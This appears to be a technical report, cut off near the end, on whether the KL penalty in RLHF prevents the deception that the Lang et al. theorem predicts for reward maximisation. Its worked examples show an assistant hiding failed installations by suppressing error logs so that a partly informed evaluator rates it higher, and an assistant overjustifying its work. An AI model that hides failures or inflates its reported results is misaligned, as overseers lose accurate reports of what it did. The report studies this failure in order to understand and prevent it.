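# Does the KL penalty in RLHF prevent the deception predicted for unconstrained reward maximisation?

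## RLHF, the KL penalty and its exact optimum

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. Evaluators compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and training then moves the language model towards outputs that the second model scores highly. The usual training objective also contains a penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the language model drifts from its starting point.

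In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied evaluators who see only part of what a system does. They proved, broadly, that a system will mislead such an evaluator or waste effort on looking good if it fully maximises the evaluator's approval at the expense of the evaluator's real aims. Their theorem does not include a KL penalty.

In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs software through a terminal, and the evaluator reads only the log. The assistant can add `2>/dev/null` to a command to discard its error messages. A failed installation then leaves a clean log, which an evaluator who is not suspicious enough prefers to one that shows the errors. Suppose this preference is slight, 60 to 40, and the starting model hides one failure in a hundred. Training rewards approval and penalises drift from the starting model. How often does the model that best balances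 the two hide failures?

The optimal policy under the KL penalty still deceives, and always more often than the starting model. How much more often depends on the weight of the penalty. In the example worked out below, the rate of deception rises from 1% to 1.6% when the weight is 1, to 39% when it is 0.1, and to 97% when it is 0.05.

### From comparisons to a reward

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) divides the RLHF pipeline into three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good example answers. They then sample pairs of answers from the fine-tuned model, ask people which answer in each pair is better, and fit a reward model to their choices. Finally, they train the language model by reinforcement learning to produce answers with high reward. The KL penalty measures drift from a fixed *base model*, written π₀, which is usually the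 fine-tuned model from the first phase. A *policy* π is any rule that assigns probabilities to the possible outputs for a prompt, so the base model is also a policy.

Comparisons are easier to collect than marks. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores to single outputs, and so asked them to pick the best of four. To get from choices to numbers, most work uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each output y a reward r(y) and sets the probability that an evaluator prefers y₁ to y₂ at

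p = exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))] = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Only the difference between the two rewards enters, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, points out. Solving for that difference gives

log[p/(1 − p)] = r(y₁) − r(y₂).

Bradley–Terry rewards are therefore measured in log-odds of preference. If people are evenly split between two responses, the reward gap is 0. A 60–40 split corresponds to a gap of 0.41, 80–20 to 1.39, and 99–1 to 4.6.

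Gaps in real data are often modest, because people disagree. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite annotator agreement rates of 68% and 72% in two RLHF studies. If annotators chose independently and every pair were equally hard, 68% agreement would correspond to an 80–20 split on each pair (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). This is only a rough estimate, since some pairs are much easier than others.

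The reward model is a neural network, often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the collected comparisons. To see what this loss recovers, take one pair of outputs on which a share p of evaluators prefers the first, and call the reward gap Δ. The average loss is

−p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(Δ)),

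and its derivative in Δ is σ(Δ) − p. The loss is lowest where σ(Δ) = p, which is where Δ equals the log-odds of p. With ample data and a flexible enough network, a slight preference thus becomes a small reward gap. The logarithm in the loss is responsible for this. Maximising the average probability of the observed choices, without the logarithm, would push Δ to infinity for any p above one half, and a 60–40 preference would end up looking like a unanimous one.

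### The penalised objective

The KL divergence of a policy π from the base model is the average, over outputs drawn from π, of the log-ratio of the two probabilities:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)].

The sum runs over all outputs y for a given prompt, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise (Gibbs' inequality). If a policy always gives the same output, and the base model gives that output with probability q, the divergence is log(1/q). It is 4.6 nats when q is one in a hundred and 13.8 nats when q is one in a million. If the base model can never produce the output, the divergence is infinite.

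Policy optimisation, the third phase, then maximises

F(π) = E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π₀),

where E_π[r] is the average reward under π and β is the *penalty coefficient*. A small β means a weak penalty. The policy that maximises F exactly is the *penalised optimum*, π_β. A policy that maximises average reward alone is an *unconstrained optimum*.

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for including the penalty. It keeps the outputs varied, it stops the policy from moving to outputs on which the reward model is unreliable, and in their story-writing tasks it kept the text coherent and on topic, qualities the evaluators had no instructions to judge. Korbak and colleagues make a stronger claim about variety, that without the penalty the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-reward outputs, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. None of these reasons concerns deception.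 Determining whether the penalty also protects against an evaluator's mistakes requires the exact form of π_β.

### Deriving the optimum

The derivation takes one prompt at a time. Writing out both terms of the objective as a single sum gives

F(π) = Σ π(y) {r(y) − β log[π(y)/π₀(y)]}.

Now take −β outside the sum, and move the reward inside the logarithm, using r/β = log exp(r/β):

F(π) = −β Σ π(y) log{π(y) / [π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)]}.

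The denominator looks like a probability distribution, but it does not yet sum to one. Let Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) be its total, and define

π_β(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Replacing the denominator by Z π_β(y) splits the logarithm into two parts:

F(π) = −β KL(π‖π_β) + β log Z.

The second term does not depend on π. By Gibbs' inequality, the first is never positive and is zero only when π = π_β. So π_β, the base model reweighted by exponentiated reward, is the unique optimum of the penalised objective. Rafailov and colleagues give this derivation in an appendix, and Korbak and colleagues derive the same identity differently.

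The identity also shows that a policy π scores exactly β KL(π‖π_β) below the best possible score, so when β is small, a policy can be quite far from π_β and still score close to the best. Trained models reach π_β only approximately. Ziegler and colleagues compared their trained policies with an estimate of the optimum on a task where they knew the reward function. They found a significant gap after two million training samples, and longer training closed most of it.

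For any two outputs a and b, Z cancels:

π_β(a)/π_β(b) = [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] × exp{[r(a) − r(b)]/β}.

When rewards are measured in log-odds, the last factor is the odds of preference raised to the power 1/β. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and exponentiated reward as the evidence. On that reading, when β is 0.1, a 60–40 preference for the clean log counts as ten independent pieces of evidence, each favouring it by 3 to 2.

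In the formula, r and β appear only as the ratio r/β, so a value of β means little without knowing the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's outputs, so those rewards are no longer raw log-odds. Dividing the reward by its standard deviation s has the same effect as multiplying β by s. To compare a β reported for rescaled rewards with a log-odds gap, one must therefore first multiply it by s. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimum.

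### A three-output example

This example applies invented numbers to the failed installation, with three possible outputs. The base model reports the failure plainly 90% of the time, hides it behind a clean log 1% of the time, and produces a garbled log the other 9%. Evaluators prefer the clean log to the plain report by 60 to 40, and the plain report to the garbled log by 80 to 20. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, so we can set the plain report's reward to 0. The clean log then has reward log(60/40) ≈ 0.41, and the garbled log has reward log(20/80) ≈ −1.39.

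At β = 1, the weights are 0.90 for the plain report, 0.01 × 1.5 = 0.015 for the hidden failure and 0.09 ÷ 4 = 0.0225 for the garbled log. Dividing each by their sum, 0.9375, gives probabilities of 96%, 1.6% and 2.4%. At β = 0.1, the plain report's weight is still 0.90, the hidden failure's rises to 0.01 × 1.5¹⁰ = 0.577, and the garbled log's is negligible. The total is 1.477, so the optimal policy hides the failure 39% of the time.

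| Penalty coefficient β | Reports failure | Hides failure | Garbled log | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (base model) | 90.0% | 1.0% | 9.0% | −0.12 | 0 |
| 1 | 96.0% | 1.6% | 2.4% | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 97.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 60.9% | 39.1% | 0.0% | 0.16 | 1.19 |
| 0.05 | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.39 | 4.36 |
| Towards 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.41 | 4.61 |

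Honest reporting first becomes more common as the penalty weakens, and then collapses. At first, plain reports replace garbled logs, which evaluators rightly dislike. An output's share grows as long as its reward is above the policy's current average, and in this example the average rises past the plain report's reward of 0 when β falls to about 0.52. Someone who tested only larger values of β would see plain reports becoming more common, and might miss that hidden failures were becoming more common too.

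### The two limits and the path between them

As β grows without bound, r/β goes to zero for every output, each exponential goes to one, and π_β returns to the base model.

For the opposite limit, suppose that the set of outputs is finite, and let r* be the highest reward among those with positive probability under π₀. Multiplying the top and bottom of the formula for π_β by exp(−r*/β) gives each output the weight π₀(y) exp{−[r* − r(y)]/β}. As β goes to zero, this weight vanishes for outputs whose reward is below r* and stays at π₀(y) for those that reach r*. The limit is therefore the base model conditioned on the highest-reward outputs that it can produce. Tied outputs keep the proportions that the base model gave them, whereas an unconstrained optimum could divide its probability among them in any way.

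If the base model gives an output probability zero, that probability stays at zero for every β, however high the output's reward. The penalty can rule out a deceptive output entirely only in this case.

Between the limits, average reward rises steadily as β falls. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the starting case. For a strong penalty, the average of any bounded quantity g moves away from its base-model value by approximately 1/β times the covariance of g and r under the base model. The extension to every β is a short calculation made for this reference, and the underlying identity is a standard one for exponentially weighted distributions. Put t = 1/β, so that the average reward is

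E[r] = Σ π₀(y) r(y) exp(t r(y)) / Z.

Differentiating this quotient in t produces two terms. The first, from the exponential on top, is the average of r² under π_β. The second comes from Z, whose derivative is Z times the average reward, and it subtracts the square of that average. Hence

dE[r]/dt = E[r²] − (E[r])² = Var(r),

with the variance taken under π_β. A variance is never negative, so lowering β never lowers the average reward, and it raises it strictly unless all the outputs that the base model can produce have the same reward. The same method gives t Var(r) as the derivative of the KL divergence, so the drift from the base model grows along the same path. All of this concerns the learned reward, which in the example goes up because more failures disappear from the log.

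### Where the objective came from, and DPO

The formula was used in control theory before it was applied to language models. In *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009) studied a class of control problems that they credit to Emanuel Todorov (2007). In these problems, a system has a "free" behaviour when nobody steers it, and steering is penalised by the KL divergence from that behaviour. The best control is the free behaviour multiplied by exponentiated negative costs and normalised, which is the same formula as π_β in different notation. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to neural networks that generate melodies and molecules, with a pretrained network as the free behaviour. They did so partly because designers often cannot fully trust hand-written rewards. Ziegler and colleagues followed them, but replaced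 the hand-written rewards with ones learned from human choices.

All formulas here use β for the weight on the KL term, but notation varies across this literature, especially the meaning of β. Shapira and colleagues write β for the inverse of the penalty coefficient, so their large β is a weak penalty. Jaques and colleagues leave the KL term unweighted and divide the reward by a constant c, which does the same job as β here. In the paper by Lang and colleagues, β instead measures how reliably the evaluator picks the option that looks better, and a larger value widens the log-odds gaps that the reward model learns.

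Many developers now skip the separate reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, the formula for π_β runs backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

r(y) = β log[π_β(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z.

Bradley–Terry needs only reward differences, so the awkward term β log Z drops out, and the probability that an evaluator prefers y₁ to y₂ becomes

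σ{β log[π_β(y₁)/π₀(y₁)] − β log[π_β(y₂)/π₀(y₂)]}.

DPO fits the policy directly to the comparisons through this expression, without reinforcement learning. It has the same penalised optimum as RLHF, at least when the comparisons cover all the outputs and the policy is flexible enough to match them. Lang and colleagues therefore extend their warning about partly informed evaluators to DPO. With the evaluators and base model from the example above and a β of 0.1, DPO's optimum would also be a policy that hides 39% of failures.

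## The deception theorem for unconstrained reward maximisation

In the three-output example, the evaluators' preference for a clean log was assumed. Lang and colleagues derive such preferences from what evaluators can see and what they believe about the parts they can't see. They then prove what happens if a policy maximises the resulting reward without a penalty.

### What the evaluator sees and believes

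The theorem is set in a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. At each step, the policy receives the current state of the environment and picks an action, which determines the next state, possibly with some randomness. A fixed number of steps produces a sequence of states, s, which takes the place of the single output y used above. Each state has a reward that reflects what the evaluator really values. The *true return*, G(s), is the sum of these rewards along the sequence, and J is a policy's average true return.

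The policy has access to the full state. The evaluator receives only an observation of each state, and different states can produce the same observation. The evaluator uses these observations to form a belief B, which assigns a probability to each sequence of states that could have produced them. A rational evaluator would compute these probabilities with Bayes' rule, but the theorem allows any belief.

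In the main example, an assistant has to install Nvidia's graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics cards. Installing the drivers is worth 1. A successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The assistant can again suppress error messages, and hiding a failure this way subtracts a further r under the evaluator's true values. A success appears in the log whether or not the assistant suppresses error messages.

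If the log confirms the drivers and contains nothing about CUDA, either the assistant stopped after the drivers, or it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error. The evaluator's *suspicion*, h, is the probability that the evaluator gives to a hidden failure, and w is the probability that a CUDA installation works. Unless stated otherwise, the numbers below use r = 1, h = 0.5 and w = 0.5.

### What RLHF learns from this evaluator

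The evaluator judges a sequence by its *observed return*, the average true return of all the sequences that might have produced the same observations, weighted by belief:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′).

O(s) denotes the observations that s produces, and the sum runs over all sequences s′. In the example, the silent log has an observed return of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, where 1 is the true return of stopping and −5 is the true return of a hidden failure. A log that shows a failed CUDA installation has an observed return of 1 − 5 = −4.

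When comparing two sequences a and b, the evaluator prefers a with probability

σ(k [G_obs(a) − G_obs(b)]).

Lang and colleagues write the reliability parameter k as β and call such an evaluator Boltzmann-rational. The silent log looks 2 units better than the visible failure, so with k = 1 the evaluator prefers it 88% of the time. A k of about 0.2 gives the 60–40 preference in the three-output example.

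Standard RLHF takes no account of the evaluator's limited view, and fits a return to the full sequences as if the evaluator had seen them. With unlimited comparisons, the fitted gap between a and b is the log-odds of preference, as for any Bradley–Terry reward:

log-odds of preferring a to b = k [G_obs(a) − G_obs(b)].

If b is fixed and a ranges over all the sequences, the fitted reward is G_obs, apart from the scale k and an added constant. A policy that maximises this reward therefore maximises J_obs, its average observed return. Lang and colleagues state this as Proposition 4.1. With no penalty, neither the scale nor the constant affects which policy is best, so a 60–40 preference for the silent log leads to the same policy as an 88–12 preference.

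The derivation assumes that each state always produces the same observation. If observations were random, each choice probability would be an average of several logistic functions, and its log-odds would no longer equal a difference in observed returns. The derivation also assumes unlimited data, so collecting more comparisons cannot bring the learned reward closer to G. J_obs would equal J if the evaluator knew exactly which policy had produced the log and reasoned perfectly about it, but Lang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic.

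### Two kinds of error and two kinds of failure

The evaluator can err in either direction. The *overestimation error* and the *underestimation error* of a sequence are

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)) and E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)).

For any one sequence, at least one of the two is zero. Once the assistant has installed the drivers, the example has four outcomes:

| Outcome after installing the drivers | True return | Observed return | E⁺ | E⁻ |
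|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installation succeeds | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| CUDA installation fails, error visible | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| CUDA installation fails, error hidden | −5 | −2 | 3 | 0 |
| Assistant stops without trying | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |

The evaluator cannot tell which of two explanations of the silent log is correct, and so overrates the assistant that hid a failure and underrates the one that stopped.

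A policy's E⁺ and E⁻ are averages over the sequences it produces, and both can be positive. Lang and colleagues call a policy misleading if it raises either average and informing if it lowers either. They then define two failures, each relative to a reference policy.

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if both its E⁺ and its J_obs are higher than the reference policy's. The definition draws on an account of deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, here a higher score on the training objective. The definition does not require the policy to have intentions or to represent the evaluator's beliefs.

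A policy shows *overjustification* if both its E⁻ and its J are lower than the reference policy's. It corrects an evaluator's opinion that was too low, but the correction does more harm than good by the evaluator's own values. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an adviser. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes but spends the full hour on it. The adviser ends up better informed, but they have no time left to plan the next steps.

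### The theorem and its proof

Let π* be a policy that maximises the true return J, and let π_obs be a policy that maximises the observed return J_obs. Suppose that observations are deterministic, that π* does not also maximise J_obs, and that π_obs does not also maximise J. Then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π* (Theorem 4.5).

The proof begins with a single sequence. If the evaluator overestimates it, E⁺ is G_obs − G and E⁻ is zero. If the evaluator underestimates it, E⁺ is zero and E⁻ is G − G_obs. In both cases, and also when the estimate is exactly right, E⁺ − E⁻ = G_obs − G. Averaging over the sequences that a policy π produces gives

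E⁺(π) − E⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

The left side is the policy's *net overestimation*. Now write the same identity for a reference policy π_ref, subtract it from the one for π, and rearrange:

[E⁺(π) − E⁺(π_ref)] + [E⁻(π_ref) − E⁻(π)] = [J_obs(π) − J_obs(π_ref)] + [J(π_ref) − J(π)].

Suppose that π has a higher observed return than π_ref but a lower true return. Both brackets on the right are then positive, so at least one bracket on the left must be positive. If the first is positive, overestimation has risen along with observed return, which is deceptive inflation. If the second is positive, underestimation has fallen along with true return, which is overjustification. This result is Lemma D.2 in the appendix, and it holds for any two policies, regardless of how they were produced.

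The theorem follows from applying the lemma to π_obs with π* as the reference. The lemma requires J(π_obs) < J(π*), which holds because π* maximises J and π_obs does not. (The appendix prints this inequality the wrong way round.) It also requires π_obs to have a higher observed return than π*, which holds because π_obs maximises J_obs and π* does not.

The proof uses unconstrained optimality only once, to show that the trained policy's observed return is at least that of the truly optimal policy. A policy that gives up some observed return to stay close to a base model might not meet this condition.

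The appendix also restates the theorem without requiring that π* fall short of the highest J_obs. A small example constructed for this reference shows why the requirement matters. Suppose a good output, worth 1, and a bad output, worth 0, look identical, and the evaluator is certain that it saw the good one. Both have an observed return of 1, so a policy that always gives the bad output maximises J_obs. This policy misleads the evaluator, and its overestimation is 1 higher than that of a policy that always gives the good output. But it meets the definition of neither deceptive inflation, because its observed return is no higher, nor overjustification, because its underestimation is no lower.

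### Hiding failed installations

Averaging over success and failure gives the returns of the three policies that install the drivers first:

| Policy | True return J | Observed return J_obs | E⁺ | E⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt CUDA with open logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Attempt CUDA with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |

Three other policies skip the drivers, and they do worse than all of these on both J and J_obs. Open logging has the highest true return, but RLHF selects hiding, which gains 1 in observed return and loses 0.5 in true return relative to open logging. The gain and the loss add up to the rise of 1.5 in overestimation, as the equation in the proof requires.

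How suspicious would the evaluator have to be to prevent this? Hiding and open logging differ only when the installation fails. The silent log then has an observed return of 1 − h(5 + r), and the visible failure has one of −4. The silent log looks better if

h < 5/(5 + r).

This threshold does not depend on the chance of success. With r = 1, it is 5/6, or about 83%. An evaluator who believes that 80% of silent logs conceal a failure will still reward the trick, because the assistant may instead have stopped after the drivers, which is so much better than a visible failure. Above the threshold, RLHF selects open logging.

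The loss in true return is only 0.5 here, but it can be larger when the evaluator is more trusting. If the evaluator's suspicion is 10%, hiding looks better for any penalty r below 45. If r is 40, the policy RLHF selects has a true return 20 lower than that of open logging.

### When suspicion does not help

If w is below one third, 10w − 5(1 − w) is negative, so a CUDA installation is too likely to fail to be worth attempting, and the truly best policy is to stop after the drivers. As long as success is possible, RLHF never leads to this policy, however suspicious the evaluator is. An attempt with errors hidden leaves the same log as stopping when it fails and a much better one when it succeeds, so on average it looks better than stopping.

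The level of suspicion only determines which of the other policies is selected. RLHF again selects hiding below the threshold, and above it selects open logging, which is overjustification. If w is 0.1 and h is 0.9, stopping is worth 1 but appears to be worth −4.4, while open logging is worth −2.5 and appears to be worth the same. RLHF therefore selects open logging, which attempts an installation that will probably fail, because a visible failure proves that the assistant is not hiding one. Compared with stopping, underestimation falls from 5.4 to 0, but true return falls by 3.5.

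In a second example, the assistant installs Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical computing. By default the log records only errors, so a successful NumPy installation does not appear in it. A verbose option also records successes, but the evaluator dislikes the long output. Stopping after Python is worth 0, a successful NumPy installation is worth 5, or 4 with verbose logging, and a failed one is worth −1. If success and failure are equally likely, the best policy is to install NumPy with default logging, which is worth 2 on average.

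This policy never looks best to the evaluator, because its log is the same as if the assistant had stopped when the installation succeeds, and worse when it fails. If the evaluator is 90% confident that a silent log means success, stopping looks best, with an observed return of 4.5 and a true return of 0. Compared with the best policy, overestimation rises from 0 to 4.5 and underestimation falls from 0.25 to 0, so both failures occur. If the evaluator is only 10% confident, verbose logging looks best. It is worth 1.5, so the assistant gives up 0.5 to prove that it did the work.

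### Experiments with a simulated evaluator

Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated evaluator who follows their model exactly. They fitted one reward per state to this evaluator's choice probabilities for 28 pairs of sequences, using logistic regression with 113,400 training updates. They then found the best policy for the fitted reward by value iteration, which computes the value of each action from the values of the states it can lead to. The procedure used no KL term or base model, so the resulting policies are unconstrained optima.

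Their four main settings all had r = 1. The CUDA example used w = 0.5 with h = 0.5, and w = 0.1 with h = 0.9. The NumPy example used confidence levels of 90% and 10%. As the calculations above predict, the learned policies were hiding errors, open logging, stopping early and verbose logging. In each setting, all ten training runs produced the same policy, but none of these policies was truly optimal.

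They also varied the penalty and the evaluator's beliefs, keeping the chance of success at 0.5. In the CUDA example, the policy switched from hiding to open logging exactly at the predicted threshold, 5/(5 + r). The NumPy results matched the theory except in four cases, where the policy used verbose logging although the theory predicted stopping. The simulated evaluator is built to satisfy the assumptions, so these results check the calculations and the training procedure, but not whether people give feedback in this way.

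### Misleading and suboptimal are different properties

The theorem compares a policy's errors with those of the best policy. The size of a policy's errors alone does not show whether the policy is suboptimal. In Example D.7, Lang and colleagues describe four outcomes, a, b, c and d. The evaluator cannot tell a from b, or c from d, and considers the two outcomes in each pair equally likely. The numbers below were invented for this report to fit two of their cases.

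Suppose first that a is worth 10, b −100, c 6 and d 4, and that attempts at d sometimes end in b. The evaluator values anything that looks like a or b at −45, and anything that looks like c or d at 5. RLHF selects c when a would have been better, so the policy is suboptimal even though the evaluator underestimates it. The policy also counts as overjustification, because the evaluator would have underestimated a by 55 and underestimates c by only 1.

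Now suppose that a is worth 10, b 8, c 2 and d 0, and that half of all attempts at a end in d. Attempting a is worth only 5 on average, so b is the best choice. RLHF also selects b, because the evaluator believes the outcome is equally likely to be a or b and so values it at 9. This policy is optimal even though the evaluator overestimates its value. Finding in an audit that ratings were too high or too low would therefore not show whether training had selected a good policy.

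### What the model leaves out

Lang and colleagues assume that evaluators are Boltzmann-rational and calculate expected returns over every possible sequence of states. They acknowledge that real evaluators do neither. They consider this assumption optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad as the ones they derive.

The paper supports this with an example in which the evaluator may choose between observations in any way. There are three actions, a, b and c, and c is the best, although it occasionally ends in outcome a. Outcomes b and c look the same, so the learned reward must treat them alike. If their shared reward is higher than the reward for a, the trained policy chooses b, because b always produces the higher-reward observation. If it is lower, the policy chooses a. No feedback can therefore make the policy prefer c to both a and b.

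The model also has a single evaluator with fixed values, and observations that depend only on the state of the environment, so it excludes cases where an AI system directly tells people what it has done. Lang and colleagues give the example of a system that manages someone's assets and assures them that the value is rising when it is not. This is a considerable simplification for chat assistants, whose output consists largely of such statements.

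### Accounting for the evaluator's beliefs

A KL penalty limits how far optimising a mistaken reward moves the policy. Another approach is to correct the reward. If developers knew what the evaluator believed on seeing each log, they could fit a return function whose belief-weighted averages matched the evaluator's choices. Lang and colleagues tried this in the same four settings, and it produced the truly optimal policy in three.

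In the setting where w and h are both 0.5, the policy still hid errors. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant used the error-hiding option, so feedback determines only the average value of these two outcomes. A return function that assigns an enormous value to success with the option and a correspondingly low value to success without it fits the feedback as well as the true one. Lang and colleagues call this freedom the *ambiguity*. Their theory predicts it in the other CUDA setting too, and they attribute the good result there to luck. They prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return.

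In practice, nobody can write down an evaluator's probabilities for every sequence of states. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace these probabilities with beliefs about features, meaning higher-level properties such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. The true return is the sum of each feature's strength multiplied by how much the evaluator values it. The observed return instead uses the strengths the evaluator believes are present. The earlier model is the special case in which every transition between states is a feature. The newer model also applies to evaluators who see everything but cannot judge it, such as someone reading a mathematical proof too hard to check.

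A simulated robot hand from 2017 illustrates the idea. Evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, so they gave positive feedback. If the learning system knew about this mistake, it could attribute the approval to grasping the ball, which is what the evaluators wanted.

Lang and Forré prove that feedback determines the true return if the evaluator's beliefs about the available observations are varied enough. This holds whenever every possible combination of feature strengths is a weighted sum of the combinations the evaluator infers from the various observations. They also show that an inexact belief model can replace the true one if it leaves no ambiguity and can represent every pair of true and observed returns that the true model allows.

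They propose building such a model by using the internal representations of a large AI model as the features. Developers could imitate the evaluator's limited understanding by showing the model only what the evaluator sees, prompting it to think like a typical human evaluator, or fine-tuning it to do so. They call this imitation the most speculative part of the proposal, partly because a prompt that changes a model's answers may leave its internal representations unchanged.

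## Which parts of the theorem survive the penalty

Deceptive inflation and overjustification are both defined relative to a reference policy, and Lang and colleagues use the policy with the highest true return. A penalised optimum falls short of that policy because of both the evaluator's mistakes and the penalty itself. It therefore helps to compare the penalised optimum with the base model as well, to see what training changed, and with the optimum that the same penalty would give under a fully informed evaluator, to isolate the effect of the evaluator's mistakes.

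Which parts survive depends on what the trained policy is compared with. Its observed return is always higher than the base model's, so training produces deceptive inflation whenever it raises overestimation error. When the comparison is with the policy that has the highest true return, the theorem applies only if β is below a threshold. Compared with the policy that would be optimal under a fully informed evaluator, the trained policy always has higher net overestimation, but it may show neither of the theorem's two failures. The proofs and examples below are original to this report except where a source is cited.

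### Adding a base model to the CUDA example

Applying the KL penalty to the CUDA example requires a base model. Suppose the base model stops after installing the drivers 50% of the time, attempts to install CUDA with open logging 49% of the time, and attempts it with errors hidden 1% of the time. As before, the reward deducted for hiding errors is r = 1, and the evaluator's suspicion and the chance of success are both 0.5. Stopping then has a true return of 1 and an observed return of −2. Open logging has a true and observed return of 3.5, while hiding errors has a true return of 3 and an observed return of 4.5.

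The assistant chooses its plan before it finds out whether the installation works, and it has no control over that outcome. The penalty therefore acts on the choice of plan. At the penalised optimum, each plan's weight is its base probability times exp(average observed return/β). This assumes the evaluator's reliability k is 1. For any other k, β/k replaces β.

| β | Stops | Logs openly | Hides errors | J | J_obs | E⁺ | E⁻ |
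|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (base model) | 50.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 2.25 | 0.76 | 0.015 | 1.500 |
| 5 | 24.9% | 73.3% | 1.8% | 2.87 | 2.15 | 0.027 | 0.747 |
| 2 | 5.9% | 91.0% | 3.1% | 3.34 | 3.20 | 0.046 | 0.178 |
| 1.16 | 0.8% | 94.6% | 4.6% | 3.46 | 3.50 | 0.069 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 86.9% | 13.1% | 3.43 | 3.63 | 0.197 | 0.000 |
| 0.2 | 0.0% | 24.8% | 75.2% | 3.12 | 4.25 | 1.128 | 0.000 |
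| Towards 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.00 | 4.50 | 1.500 | 0 |

### Compared with the base model

The base model is itself a candidate for the penalised objective, and its KL divergence from itself is zero. Since π_β is the best candidate,

J_obs(π_β) − β KL(π_β‖π₀) ≥ J_obs(π₀).

Observed return therefore rises by at least β KL(π_β‖π₀). This bound is positive unless π_β and π₀ are identical, which happens only if everything the base model can produce looks equally good to the evaluator.

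For the KL penalty, the exact rise is also available. A policy π scores β KL(π‖π_β) below the best possible score, as the derivation of π_β showed, so the base model scores β KL(π₀‖π_β) below it. Adding this shortfall to the inequality turns it into an equation:

J_obs(π_β) − J_obs(π₀) = β [KL(π_β‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖π_β)].

At β = 2, the two divergences are 0.47 and 0.75 nats. Twice their sum is 2.44, which equals the rise from 0.76 to 3.20 in the table.

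Training under the penalty always raises observed return, so it produces deceptive inflation relative to the base model exactly when it also raises E⁺. In the table, E⁺ rises at every finite β because hiding looks better than the other plans, so training increases its share. No finite penalty therefore prevents deceptive inflation in this example.

However, the definition does not require harm. At β = 2, the assistant hides errors about three times as often as it did before training, but its true return has risen from 2.25 to 3.34. This is because training shifted probability away from stopping, and most of it went to open logging, which is worth 2.5 more than stopping. As the penalty goes to zero, the true return approaches 3, still above the base model's. A developer who checked only whether training had made the assistant more useful would find that it had, at any β.

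If the true return falls, either overjustification or deceptive inflation must occur, or both. Lemma D.2 still guarantees this, because it holds for any two policies and the rise in observed return is already certain. True return does fall in the CUDA example with a 10% chance of success and a suspicion of 0.9. Stopping is now the best plan, with a true return of 1, but it has the worst observed return, −4.4. With the same base model and β = 2, the probability of stopping drops from 50% to 28%, and true return falls from −0.76 to −1.53. This is overjustification, because underestimation error drops from 2.70 to 1.51, and also deceptive inflation, because overestimation error rises slightly, from 0.0054 to 0.0065.

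To see in general when true return falls, write it as observed return minus net overestimation. Its change is then

J(π_β) − J(π₀) = [J_obs(π_β) − J_obs(π₀)] − [rise in net overestimation].

Training lowers the true return only if net overestimation rises by more than observed return does, and an evaluator with small enough errors cannot cause this. In a post summarising an ICML 2025 paper, written with Leon Lang and others, Lukas presents a general result of this kind for any continuous penalty that is lowest at a reference policy, such as the KL penalty from the base model. If the reward model's training data gives positive probability to every state-action pair, and the reference policy is not already optimal for the true reward under the penalty, then there is a level of average reward error below which the penalised optimum has a higher true return than the reference policy.

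Lukas warns that the required error may be too small to reach in practice. When the evaluator is only partly informed, more data cannot remove the errors that come from the evaluator's beliefs. Those errors leave true return higher in one of the two CUDA settings above and lower in the other.

### A suspicious evaluator may not be enough

If the evaluator's suspicion is above 5/6, RLHF without a penalty does not select hiding in the main CUDA setting, but RLHF with a penalty can still produce deceptive inflation relative to the base model.

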